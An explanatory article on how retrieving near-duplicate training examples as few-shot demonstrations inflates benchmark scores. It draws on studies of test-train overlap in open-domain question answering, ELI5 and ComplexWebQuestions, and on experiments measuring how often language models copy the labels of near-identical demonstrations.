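# How retrieved training examples inflate few-shot benchmark scores, and why the effect differs by difficulty level

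## Few-shot prompting, retrieved examples and what counts as leakage

Few-shot prompting, or in-context learning, means putting solved examples of a task, called demonstrations, in a language model's prompt before the question. The model's weights do not change. Researchers use the method on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and the score depends a good deal on which demonstrations the model receives. Many methods therefore search a large store of solved examples for the ones most similar to each test question, which usually raises scores. Some of the increase may come from the store containing the test question itself, or one so similar that the model can copy its answer, and that part of the increase measures lookup. The size of that part varies between benchmarks, and often between the easy and hard questions in a single benchmark.

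Most benchmarks have three splits. Developers fit a system on the training split, choose its settings on the development split and report a score on the test split, which should be new to the system. The test score can stand in for performance on future questions only if the splits stay separate. Data leakage is a failure of that separation. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, traced it to how researchers collect, sample and pre-process data. They sorted it into eight types and found reports of errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. Their cases concern models fitted to data. Few-shot prompting involves no fitting, but the prompt can still contain the test answer.

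### From random demonstrations to retrieved ones

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set the conventions for few-shot prompting. For each test item, the researchers drew K demonstrations at random from the task's training split. K was typically between 10 and 100, because that was how many fitted into the model's input, and they chose it using the development split where they could. A random draw from tens of thousands of examples will seldom include one that closely resembles the test question.

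Randomly drawn demonstrations still help. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave 12 models 16 randomly drawn demonstrations each on classification and multiple-choice tasks, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with text from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. So a good part of the benefit came from seeing what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, none of which requires leaking a test answer. It is less clear how far this holds for open-ended questions, which have no short list of possible answers.

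When demonstrations are drawn at random, accuracy depends partly on luck. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tried five random sets of demonstrations on a sentiment task and got accuracies from 86.9% to 95.8%. They then took 100 items from Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions with short answers, and compared the ten most similar training examples with the ten least similar. Accuracy was 46% with the similar examples and 31% with the dissimilar ones. From this they built a method that retrieves demonstrations separately for each test question, which became the starting point for most later work.

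The procedure has five steps:

1. Embed the pool. A sentence encoder, which is a separate and much smaller network, turns every question x_i in the retrieval pool (here, the whole training split) into a vector v_i.
2. Embed the test question with the same encoder, giving v_test.
3. Score each pool item by similarity, either as the negative distance −‖v_test − v_i‖ or as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
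4. Take the k items with the highest scores.
5. Build the prompt: write out the k questions with their answers, one after another, add the test question, and let the model continue.

The search compares the test question with the questions in the pool, and the procedure uses the pool answers only at the last step. The procedure does not limit how similar a pool item may be to the test question, so if the pool contains a copy, the copy ranks first.

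Liu and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour baseline, which returns the answer of the most similar pool item and involves no language model at all. On three factual benchmarks the percentages of exactly correct answers were these:

| Benchmark | Random demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations | Nearest-neighbour baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| WebQuestions | 41.0 | 50.2 | 23.9 |
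| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 62.4 | 26.2 |

The retrieval gain, meaning the score with retrieved demonstrations minus the score with random ones, is 13 points on Natural Questions and about 3 on TriviaQA. Because the baseline scored well below the full method, Liu and colleagues reasonably concluded that retrieval and GPT-3 each contribute something. But the baseline only returns the answer to a different factual question, which should fail nearly every time, and the last column shows that it succeeded about one time in four. A few very common answers might explain some of those successes, but most are more likely due to the pool already holding the answers to many test questions.

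In their sentiment experiment, by contrast, the pool came from one dataset of film reviews and the test items from another, so the pool was unlikely to contain copies of test items. Retrieval still raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%, although accuracy varied by almost three points between random draws.

### What counts as leakage

A pool can contain the test item itself, a close match to it, or items that are merely related. A close match is a pool item so similar that its answer, or a trivial edit of its answer, is correct for the test item. Prompt leakage covers only the test item itself and close matches.

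A demonstration pool can contain the test item itself when a benchmark has no training split. The original Winograd set of pronoun puzzles has none, so Brown and colleagues drew their demonstrations from the set they were testing on. The remedy is to remove the current question from the pool. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, did so when they compared random with retrieved demonstrations on a set of bank customers' queries, and they also removed duplicates with the same text. In another experiment, they generated worked solutions to the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and used the 133 that reached the right answer as demonstrations on the same benchmark. They do not mention excluding the tested question from these demonstrations. Without that exclusion, a prompt of 32 solutions would contain the answers to 32 of the 198 test questions.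 Accuracy levelled off after four demonstrations and then declined, a pattern that copying would not produce, so they may well have excluded the tested question.

Close matches usually come from how a dataset was split. If a dataset contains repeated items and its builders split it at random, some of those items end up in both the training and test sets. For example, *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that 23.2% of the test items in one synthetic reasoning task also appeared in its training set. Other matches are rewordings. One Natural Questions test item asks which garden served as the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. The demonstrations that Liu and colleagues retrieved for it included the same question in slightly different words, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 then correctly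 answered "The Persian gardens", whereas with random demonstrations it had named the Shalimar gardens. Liu and colleagues presented this as retrieval supplying a helpful detail, but it is leakage by the definition above.

A second example from the same paper is legitimate. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered the Library of Congress with random demonstrations and Melvil Dewey with retrieved ones. The retrieved demonstrations included a question about where the name Jack Russell came from, answered with the name of a clergyman. The name Melvil Dewey did not appear in the prompt, but the demonstrations showed what kind of answer was expected, which is what demonstrations are for. A third example falls between legitimate use and leakage. The test question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, and one retrieved question mentions the statue of Zeus at Olympia.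 The correct answer, Olympia, is in the prompt, but as part of a question about something else.

A pool can be limited to related items. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) compared 110 test questions with 174 questions generated from the training videos, using four measures of similarity. No pair reached 0.8 on any measure, although the two sets clearly shared subject matter. This rules out reused wording, but it is weaker evidence against reused answers, since two questions can differ in every word and still have the same answer.

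Training contamination is a separate problem, in which the model was trained on test items or close matches to them. It is severe in some current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models by giving them ordinary few-shot prompts, letting them continue past their answers, and counting the other test items they wrote out in full. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval together with their reference solutions, none of which was in its input. Marking those problems wrong cut its HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. The model might have solved some of them without having seen them in training, so 3.66 is a lower bound on its score without contamination.

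Prompt leakage can occur even when the answer isn't in the model's weights, and anyone with the prompts can check them for it. Prompt leakage and training contamination can also mask each other. A retrieval gain is the difference between the same model's scores with and without retrieved examples, so an answer already in the weights raises both scores and leaves less room for retrieval to help. A badly contaminated model could therefore show a small retrieval gain even when the pool contains many close matches.

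### Few examples in the prompt, thousands in the pool

Retrieving related items is sensible, especially for a company with an archive of solved cases, but it is questionable whether the result should be called "few-shot". Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, pointed out that retrieval methods assume a fully labelled training set, and that earlier papers hardly discussed the cost of labelling one. The pools that Liu and colleagues searched held between 3,400 and 120,000 labelled examples.

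Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) took a stricter view in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They objected to papers that showed a model a handful of examples but used many more to choose the prompt. They argued that such methods are not few-shot and should be compared with supervised systems that have the same total amount of labelled data. They were writing about tuning, but the argument also applies to retrieval, because a method that searches 79,000 labelled questions for the best 64 draws on all 79,000.

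The effect of pool size seems to depend on the task. In *In-Context Learning on a Budget*, Berger, Baumel and Stanovsky (2024) studied tasks that label each word of a sentence, such as picking out names. A pool of roughly 200 labelled sentences gave over 88% of the performance of the whole training set. On Natural Questions, Liu and colleagues enlarged the pool from 1,000 to 70,000 questions, and the score with retrieval kept climbing while the score with random demonstrations barely moved. A bigger pool contains more relevant examples and also more close matches to the test questions, so we can't separate their effects from the curve alone.

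### Complexity and novelty

Benchmarks often sort their items into difficulty levels, and "difficult" can mean two things. An item may be complex, with many steps or a long answer. Or it may be novel, unlike anything in the training split. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines the novelty kind formally and calls it generalization difficulty:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Here H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that performs well enough on the test, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the program still needed once you have the shortest program that was optimal in training. The ratio runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 when the training solution already works on the test, however long that solution is.

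*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. A model that has seen three problems of a certain style may need real reasoning to solve the fourth. After 10,000 of them, it may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern, because the next problem is just as complex but no longer novel.

Retrieval helps most when the pool contains items similar to the test item, regardless of how complex the test item is. A model can solve a ten-step problem by lookup if the pool contains a duplicate, but it gets no such help with a one-step question about a fact the pool lacks. Easy items should therefore gain most from leakage only where simple items are also the ones most similar to items in the pool. This is common, because short items have fewer ways to differ from one another, but it is not guaranteed.

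One experiment by Liu and colleagues split its test items by novelty. The task was to write a sentence describing selected cells of a Wikipedia table. For tables that shared many column headers with the training split, retrieved demonstrations raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference sentence, from 31.2 to 47.8. For tables that shared none, BLEU rose from 25.6 to 32.9, less than half the gain. Shared headers don't make two tables close matches, though, and much of the extra gain may come from legitimately learning how people describe, say, a basketball player's season.

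### Splitting the gain into its parts

Some simple accounting connects the share of close matches to the scores. Let w_d be the share of a benchmark's items at difficulty level d, and m_d the share of that level's items that have a close match in the pool. Let g_match be the average retrieval gain on items with a close match, and g_other the average on the rest. Then:

gain_d = m_d × g_match + (1 − m_d) × g_other

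headline gain = sum over levels of w_d × gain_d

inflation = sum over levels of w_d × m_d × (g_match − g_other)

Inflation is the part of the retrieval gain that disappears when close matches are removed from the pool. The formula subtracts g_other because an item that loses its close match still receives the next most similar demonstrations, which should help it about as much as they help other items.

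Here is an invented example, with g_match at 30 points and g_other at 2:

| Level | Share of items | Share with a close match | Gain in points | Part due to close matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 40% | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Hard | 20% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.6 |

In this example, the overall gain is 8.6 points, of which 6.6 are inflation. The easy level accounts for 5.6 of those 6.6 points because it has the most items and the most matches. Without the inflation, retrieved examples raise scores by 2 points at every level, so the differences between levels come entirely from the close matches. Someone who saw only the gains by level might wrongly conclude that retrieved examples teach simple skills well and hard ones badly.

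Real data will not fully satisfy the formula's assumptions. Items with a close match are probably more common kinds of question, so their next-best neighbours may also be better than average. If so, the formula overstates inflation. Removing the matches and rerunning the test is a more reliable way to measure it.

It also uses the same g_match at every level, which cannot be right when scores are near 100%. Suppose the model in the example already gets 95% of easy items right with random demonstrations, whether or not the items have a close match. A close match can then add at most 5 points, and the easy level gains 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 points, less than the medium level's 4.8. Scores that high are common. For example, Upasani and colleagues measured 94.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 4 demonstrations and 94.8% with 32. Easy items tend to have more close matches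 but less room to gain from them, so a benchmark can leak heavily at its easiest level with almost no increase in the score there.

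## Open-domain question answering: test questions already answered in the training split

The nearest-neighbour baseline that Liu and colleagues ran beside GPT-3 was right about one time in four, although it only returned the answer to another question. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) had already found the likely reason in the same three benchmarks, in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. All three benchmarks are split at random, and many of their questions appear twice in slightly different words, though none appears twice word for word. Open-domain question answering means answering factual questions with no accompanying text. Natural Questions and WebQuestions take their questions from search engine queries, and TriviaQA takes its questions from trivia websites.

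### Counting the repeats

Lewis and colleagues measured two kinds of overlap. A test item has answer overlap if one of its accepted answers is also an accepted answer in the training split, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It has question overlap if some training question is a paraphrase of it and has the same answer. A program can count answer overlap, but programs don't identify paraphrases reliably, so the researchers took 1,000 items from each test set and had three experts compare each item with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. Two people labelled the same 100 items and agreed 93% of the time.

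| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Answer overlap | Question overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79,168 | 3,610 | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 78,785 | 11,313 | 71.7% | 33.6% |
| WebQuestions | 3,778 | 2,032 | 57.9% | 27.5% |

Answer overlap is weak evidence of leakage, since the same answer, such as "David Bowie", can fit many different questions. TriviaQA's answer overlap is high partly because it accepts almost 14 versions of each answer on average, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions. Question overlap is more serious because it means the pool contains a close match to the test question. WebQuestions has 27.5% question overlap even though its training split is one-twentieth the size of the others, probably because its questions are shorter and less varied.

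Lewis and colleagues examined 100 pairs of overlapping test and training questions and found that 81 differed by only a word or two, such as "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Another 14 required some skill at recognising paraphrases to match, and the other 5 required real understanding. Repeated test questions in Natural Questions had an average of 2.8 duplicates in the training split.

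A few of the published pairs are not really the same question. One pair from WebQuestions matches a test question about where bin Laden was found and killed with a training question about the country in which he was killed. The dataset's answer to both is Abbottabad, so a system that copies the training answer is still marked correct.

### Scores on repeated and new questions

Lewis and colleagues then broke down the scores of five question-answering systems. These are systems of 2020, long since overtaken, and their developers had trained all of them on question-answer pairs from the benchmarks. Three look up passages in Wikipedia before answering: DPR, RAG and Fusion-in-Decoder. The other two, T5-11B and BART, answer from their weights alone. On Natural Questions, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

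| System | All questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

On repeated questions, the five systems score within ten points of one another, and the best is T5-11B, which is second to last overall. Nearly all the difference between strong and weak systems comes from the other questions. Fusion-in-Decoder scores 25 points higher than BART overall, and repeated questions account for only about one of those points (32.5% of the test set times a 3.7-point difference). Repeated questions account for roughly 22 of BART's 26.5 points and 23 of Fusion-in-Decoder's 51.4.

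Scores drop similarly on the other benchmarks. Fusion-in-Decoder falls from 87.5 on TriviaQA's repeated questions to 42.8 on those with no overlap, and RAG falls from 81.0 to 21.1 on WebQuestions. BART gets only 0.8 on the no-overlap questions in TriviaQA and 1.6 on those in WebQuestions, so it had learned almost nothing beyond the training answers. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), a separate experiment with BART on WebQuestions, counted 604 correct answers that were also training answers and 5 that were not. Those 5 were recombinations of words from training answers and from the question.

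Memorisation doesn't explain the whole fall. Questions without answer overlap tend to have rarer answers, as Lewis and colleagues acknowledge, and rare facts are harder to find. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2020) gives a rough measure of this effect. It reports how often the top 100 search results for a Natural Questions item included a passage with the answer. BM25, a word-matching formula that involves no training on the questions, found such a passage for 81.2% of repeated questions and 70.6% of those with no overlap. DPR's trained search did so for 93.2% and 76.8%. BM25 could not have memorised anything, so its drop of 10.6 points, though much smaller than the falls of 37 to 68 points in the table, suggests that part of those falls comes from the no-overlap questions being harder.

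In *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) examined what makes new questions hard. They called a question compositional if all its parts occurred in training questions but never together, and novel-entity if it named something that no training question had named. On Natural Questions, Fusion-in-Decoder, which can search Wikipedia, scored 78.9 on questions repeated from training, 47.7 on novel-entity questions and 40.0 on compositional ones. T5-11B scored 81.5, 12.6 and 17.5. A system with access to Wikipedia therefore does fairly well on unfamiliar names and less well on unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. On compositional questions, 63.2% of T5-11B's answers had appeared in training.

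### Returning the nearest answer

Lewis and colleagues also built a nearest-neighbour baseline, which amounts to the usual procedure for retrieving demonstrations with k set to 1 and the language model taken out. Using DPR's question vectors to measure similarity, it scored:

| Benchmark | All questions | Question overlap | Answer overlap only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
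| TriviaQA | 28.9 | 81.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| WebQuestions | 26.4 | 78.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 |

The zeros follow from the definition, because returning a training answer must fail when no training answer is correct. A cruder version that compared only words, with more weight on rare ones, still scored 22.2, 23.5 and 19.4 overall. The overall scores in the table, which come mostly from repeated questions, are close to those that Liu and colleagues later got from their own baseline with a different encoder.

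Whenever the baseline is right, the top-ranked demonstration contains the full correct answer, so a model that knew nothing about the subject could score by copying it. On Natural Questions, a single demonstration supplies the answer to more than a quarter of the test questions. With 64 demonstrations, the share must be at least as large, because the prompt also includes lower-ranked duplicates.

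A training question can also resemble a test question but have a different answer. Liu, Lewis and colleagues give the example of a test question about the next episode of *Scandal*, paired with a training question about the next episode of *Fairy Tail*. Copying the date from that demonstration would give the wrong answer. Most of the baseline's failures on new questions are presumably like this.

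This small system beat the trained BART model on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On repeated questions, it also beat the trained DPR model on TriviaQA (81.5 to 80.4) and WebQuestions (78.8 to 74.1), so reading Wikipedia gave DPR no advantage over looking up the old answer for repeated questions in those two datasets.

A system that looks up stored answers does not always depend on overlap between the training and test splits. RePAQ searches 65 million question-answer pairs that a program generated in advance, and returns the answer of the best match. Liu, Lewis and colleagues found that it scored 47.3 on Natural Questions, above both RAG and DPR, with 34.2 on compositional questions and 36.9 on novel-entity ones. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) reports that a system of the same kind won the contest for the smallest program to reach 25% accuracy,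 on test questions that the organisers had newly collected and kept hidden. Its builders had generated its questions from Wikipedia, so it was doing the task by preparing answers beforehand. The ordinary baseline is a problem because it takes its answers from the benchmark's own training split.

### ELI5: a filter that missed the paraphrases

Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this kind of overlap when they built *ELI5*, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that call for answers of a paragraph or more. To stop models from doing well by memorising related examples, they compared every pair of questions using TF-IDF similarity, which counts the words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. They drew the validation and test questions only from those with no close neighbour.

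Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, checked how well this had worked. For each of 300 validation questions, they retrieved the seven most similar training questions, using a search that compares meaning. Three crowd workers judged whether each pair asked the same question, shared only a topic, or did neither, and the researchers then verified the labels by hand. At least one paraphrase appeared in training for 81% of the validation questions, and every validation question had a training question on the same topic. The workers agreed only moderately, so the 81% figure is approximate.

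The TF-IDF filter compares only words, so it can miss two questions that ask the same thing in different words. Krishna and colleagues also tried a neural network trained to detect paraphrases, and it flagged just 46% of the same 300 questions. Their copy of the dataset had 272,634 training questions, whereas Fan and colleagues describe 237,000, and the additional questions may account for some of the overlap. *New Methods & Metrics for LFQA tasks* (Mahapatra, Blagojevic and colleagues, 2021) confirmed substantial overlap by comparing sentence vectors, though less than Krishna and colleagues had reported. It also describes a newer version of ELI5 with most of the paraphrases removed.

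The many repeated questions in ELI5 barely affected the scores of the leading system at the time, built by Krishna and colleagues. It scored 24.3 ROUGE-L on validation questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on those without, although the second group had only 53 questions. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer.

The explanation seems to be that ROUGE-L barely reflects whether an answer is right. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0, better than RAG's 16.1. On the full validation set, the leading system scored 24.4 and the longest human answer scored 21.2, yet people comparing the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. Copying the longest answer attached to any of the seven nearest training questions scored 21.1, which also beat RAG, but length alone raises ROUGE-L. A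 metric that doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones can't measure how much a leaked answer helps. So although ELI5 is good evidence that filters miss paraphrases, it is poor evidence of how much paraphrases inflate scores.

### ComplexWebQuestions: many questions from one seed

The overlap in ComplexWebQuestions came from how its builders wrote the questions. They started from WebQuestionsSP, a set of 4,737 simple questions, each with a formal query that retrieves its answer from the Freebase database. They added a condition to a query, generated a clumsy English question from the result, and paid people to rewrite it naturally. For example, a question about which films Robert Pattinson has starred in became a question about which Pattinson film Erwin Stoff produced. Each simple question, or seed, could yield several complex ones. The builders split the resulting 34,689 questions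 at random.

Talmor and Berant (2018), in *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset*, describe a flaw in their own dataset, which contains several questions built from the same seed question. The seed "Who was the president of Pakistan in 1980?" produced three questions, which refer to Pakistan as the nation that uses the Pakistani rupee, the country that contains Balochistan, and the country whose capital is Islamabad. The answer to all three is Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. A model trained on one of them can learn to connect "Pakistan" and "1980" with his name, and then answer another without working out which country it means.

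A random split almost guarantees that this will happen. If a seed yields n questions and each has a probability p of going into the training split, the chance that a given test question has at least one sibling in training is

1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

When p is 0.7, the chance is 70% for a seed with two questions, 91% for one with three, and 99.9% for one with seven. The dataset averages more than seven questions per seed. Siblings can have different answers, since another Pattinson question may be about a different film, but even those siblings narrow the choice to a short list.

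Talmor and Berant fixed the split by dividing the seeds first, so that all the questions from one seed went to the same side. They then compared systems on the old and new development sets. Each system searches the web, either with the whole question or after breaking it into simpler ones, and a reading model picks the answer out of the results. The scores are the percentage of questions for which the top answer was right:

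| System | Original split | Split by seed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question, reader trained elsewhere | 20.4 | 20.5 |
| Question broken up, reader trained elsewhere | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| Whole question, reader trained on this dataset | 47.8 | 30.6 |
| Question broken up, reader trained on this dataset | 55.0 | 31.1 |

The first two rows are a control. A reader that had never seen the training split scored about the same on both versions, so the new development set is not much harder. The trained readers lost 17 and 24 points on the new version. Training on the dataset seemed to add 26 or 27 points on the original split, but 10 and 3.5 on the new one. The trained reader also had a different design, so training may not account for all of those gains. The leak also distorted the comparison between methods. With trained readers, breaking the question up appeared to help by 7 points before the repair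 and by half a point after it.

These questions are complex, with several conditions and sometimes an intermediate answer to find, but they are not novel, because the training split contains the same seed questions with the conditions rearranged. A benchmark builder can easily create this overlap by generating hard questions from a small stock of easy ones, and a difficulty level based on the number of steps doesn't measure it.

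The repair may also be incomplete. WebQuestionsSP comes from WebQuestions, where Lewis and colleagues found paraphrases of 27.5% of test questions in the training split. Two seed questions with the same meaning but different wording can still fall on opposite sides of the new split, and Talmor and Berant don't report checking for this.

### From trained systems to prompted ones

Nearly all of these systems learned from the training split through weight updates, so their scores on each subset do not apply to prompting. But the overlap depends only on the questions and is the same for any model. If the retrieval pool is the Natural Questions training split, about a third of the test questions have a close match in it.

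A leaked example may even raise scores more in a prompt than in training data. In *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022) studied models that rank search results. They found that 69% of the queries in one well-known test had near-duplicates among the queries that researchers commonly train on. When they trained models on a fixed number of leaked examples, the benefit of the leak shrank as they added more clean examples. Their leaked queries came with documents from a different collection, so the effect is probably weaker than in question answering. Retrieving demonstrations avoids this dilution, because the search picks the duplicate out of 79,000 examples and puts it in the prompt.

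Liu and colleagues did not break down GPT-3's scores by overlap, so it is unclear how much of its 13-point retrieval gain on Natural Questions was inflation. Inflation could account for nearly all of the gain. Suppose GPT-3 with random demonstrations scored 28.6% on repeated questions, the same as on the rest, and with retrieved ones matched the nearest-neighbour baseline's 69.4%. The gain on repeated questions would be 40.8 points. Since these make up 32.5% of the test questions, they would add 13.3 points to the overall score, slightly more than the whole measured gain. Both suppositions are guesses, however. Repeated questions are probably about better-known facts, which GPT-3 would have answered more often even with random demonstrations. Their contribution would then be smaller, and some of the measured gain could be legitimate help on the other questions. TriviaQA has just as much question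 overlap, but retrieval gained only 3 points there, perhaps because GPT-3 could already answer 59% of the questions.

The choice of encoder also mattered. On TriviaQA, demonstrations retrieved with a general-purpose encoder gave a score of 57.5, compared with 59.2 for random ones. When the encoder was further trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing, the score rose to 62.4. An encoder that recognises paraphrases well will find more of the leaked questions, but also more relevant examples in general, so either could explain the gain.

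Researchers still use these test sets. *Model What Matters* (2026) evaluates search agents on Natural Questions and TriviaQA test sets of 3,610 and 11,313 questions, the same sizes as those Lewis and colleagues examined. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026) trains agents on 5,000 questions sampled from the training splits of Natural Questions and another benchmark, and tests them on the full Natural Questions test set. This small sample leaves out most of the duplicates. Even if all 5,000 questions came from Natural Questions, only about 5% of the test questions would have a duplicate in the sample. A few-shot method that searches the whole training split can retrieve any of the duplicates.

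## What a model does with a near-identical solved example

A duplicate in the prompt raises a score only if the model uses it. The nearest-neighbour baseline always returns the stored answer, but a language model can also use its own knowledge and the other demonstrations. To test how far models follow a duplicate, researchers have planted one in the prompt, sometimes with the wrong answer.

### A copy with the right label or the wrong one

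Min and colleagues had found that random labels on the demonstrations barely lower accuracy. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, showed that this holds only when the demonstrations are unlike the test item. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on classifying customer reviews as positive or negative. Random labels made little difference when they chose the demonstrations at random, but did significantly worse than correct labels when they retrieved the reviews most similar to the test item. They called this the copying effect, meaning that the model tends strongly to predict the label of any demonstration that is very similar to the test item.

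To measure it, they put the test review itself among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label, and counted how often the model predicted the label shown. They used CR, a dataset of customer reviews, and also tested GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

| Label on the copy | GPT-J predictions that match it | GPT-NeoX predictions that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
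| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |
| Both cases together | 82.3% | 88.0% |

The figures are higher when the copy has the right label, but the models would have got most of those reviews right anyway. With randomly drawn demonstrations, GPT-J scored 84.4% on CR and GPT-NeoX 85.5%, so a correctly labelled copy added only 6 to 9 points. The figures for wrong labels are better evidence of copying. CR has two labels, so a model that follows the wrong one 73.9% of the time is right 26.1% of the time, 58 points below its accuracy with random demonstrations.

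A rough calculation separates copying from ordinary success. Suppose a model copies the label on a share c of items and answers the rest with accuracy a. Then:

matches a right label = c + (1 − c) × a

matches a wrong label = c + (1 − c) × (1 − a)

The two add up to 1 + c, whatever a is. That puts c at about 65% for GPT-J and 76% for GPT-NeoX. It also gives the gain from a correctly labelled copy, compared with having no copy:

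g_match = c × (1 − a)

The formula predicts gains of 10 and 11 points here, somewhat more than the actual gains. If c is 65%, a close match adds about 3 points where the model gets 95% of items right without it, and about 45 points where it gets 30% right. This assumes that models copy equally often at every difficulty level, which may well be false.

Similar sentences can have the same effect as identical ones. In another experiment on CR, Lyu and colleagues took the sentences nearest to each test review from a large text collection and gave them random labels. GPT-J scored 62.1%, compared with 73.2% with no demonstrations. They then used the sentences next to those neighbours in the collection, which are on similar subjects to the review but less like it in wording, and replaced the labels with synonyms so that the model could not simply copy the labels. The score rose to 80.1%.

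*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) traces how copying works inside a small network trained on sequences of images and labels. The copying depends on attention heads, which carry information from one position in the input to another. Heads in the first layer add information about each image to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer match the test image to the most similar labelled image and copy that image's label. Including exact copies of the test image in the training sequences helped this mechanism form. Larger language models seem to have a similar mechanism. When Lyu and colleagues switched off the heads most responsible for copying in prompts with random labels, accuracy rose, especially when the demonstrations were the test input's nearest neighbours.

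### One copy or four

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, ran a similar test and drew a different conclusion. They used ten demonstrations from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and averaged the results over open models from the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families. They included zero, one or four copies of the test sentence. They also varied the labels. Some prompts used the normal labels, some swapped positive and negative throughout, and some used arbitrary labels such as A and B. Each copy carried the label that counted as correct in that prompt.

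A single copy raised accuracy with swapped and arbitrary labels, but not with normal labels, where accuracy was already high. It never produced perfect accuracy. Four copies did so with all three kinds of label, and the models hardly differed. Kossen and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not a nearest-neighbour predictor, because a single example has limited influence. They thought this limit was sensible, since any one example might be mislabelled.

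A copy can change most predictions without changing all of them, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Kossen and colleagues were looking for perfect copying, and GPT-J and GPT-NeoX did not copy perfectly either.

The two studies also differed in method. Lyu and colleagues used channel scoring, which picks the label that makes the review most probable, whereas Kossen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the labels. If the prompt already contains a label followed by the same review word for word, the review becomes very probable after that label, so channel scoring may encourage copying. The studies used different models, datasets and numbers of demonstrations. A wrong label in Lyu and colleagues' test and the swapped labels in Kossen and colleagues' both contradict what the model can infer from the review, but the swapped labels agree with all the other demonstrations,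 which should have made copying easier. Without both tests on the same model, it's hard to say which difference matters most.

What the model learned in training probably also matters. According to *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024), models can rely on the labels of similar examples when that knowledge is insufficient. This would explain why one copy helped with arbitrary labels, which no model could have learned beforehand, but not with normal ones. It would also mean that c is higher on hard items, which would widen the gap between levels.

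Real retrieval pools may be closer to the four-copy case. Lewis and colleagues found an average of 2.8 training duplicates for each repeated test question in Natural Questions, and a prompt with dozens of retrieved demonstrations has room for all of them. If the duplicates agree on the answer, the model is likely to give that answer.

A demonstration's position in the prompt may matter too. In another experiment, Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to swapped labels partway through the prompt, or the other way round. Once the prompt contained equal numbers of both, the models' predictions favoured whichever kind came later. Many retrieval methods place the most similar demonstration just before the test question, where it probably has the most influence.

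### When a vote does as well as the model

If a model mostly copies the labels of retrieved examples, a simple vote over those labels should score about as well. Bertini Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, tested this with IDEFICS, an open model with 9 billion parameters that accepts images and text. For each test item, they retrieved similar items from the whole training split. Their baseline let the same retrieved items vote:

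answer = the label R with the largest sum of exp(S_i) over the retrieved items labelled R

Here S_i is the similarity between retrieved item i and the test item, so closer items get more weight.

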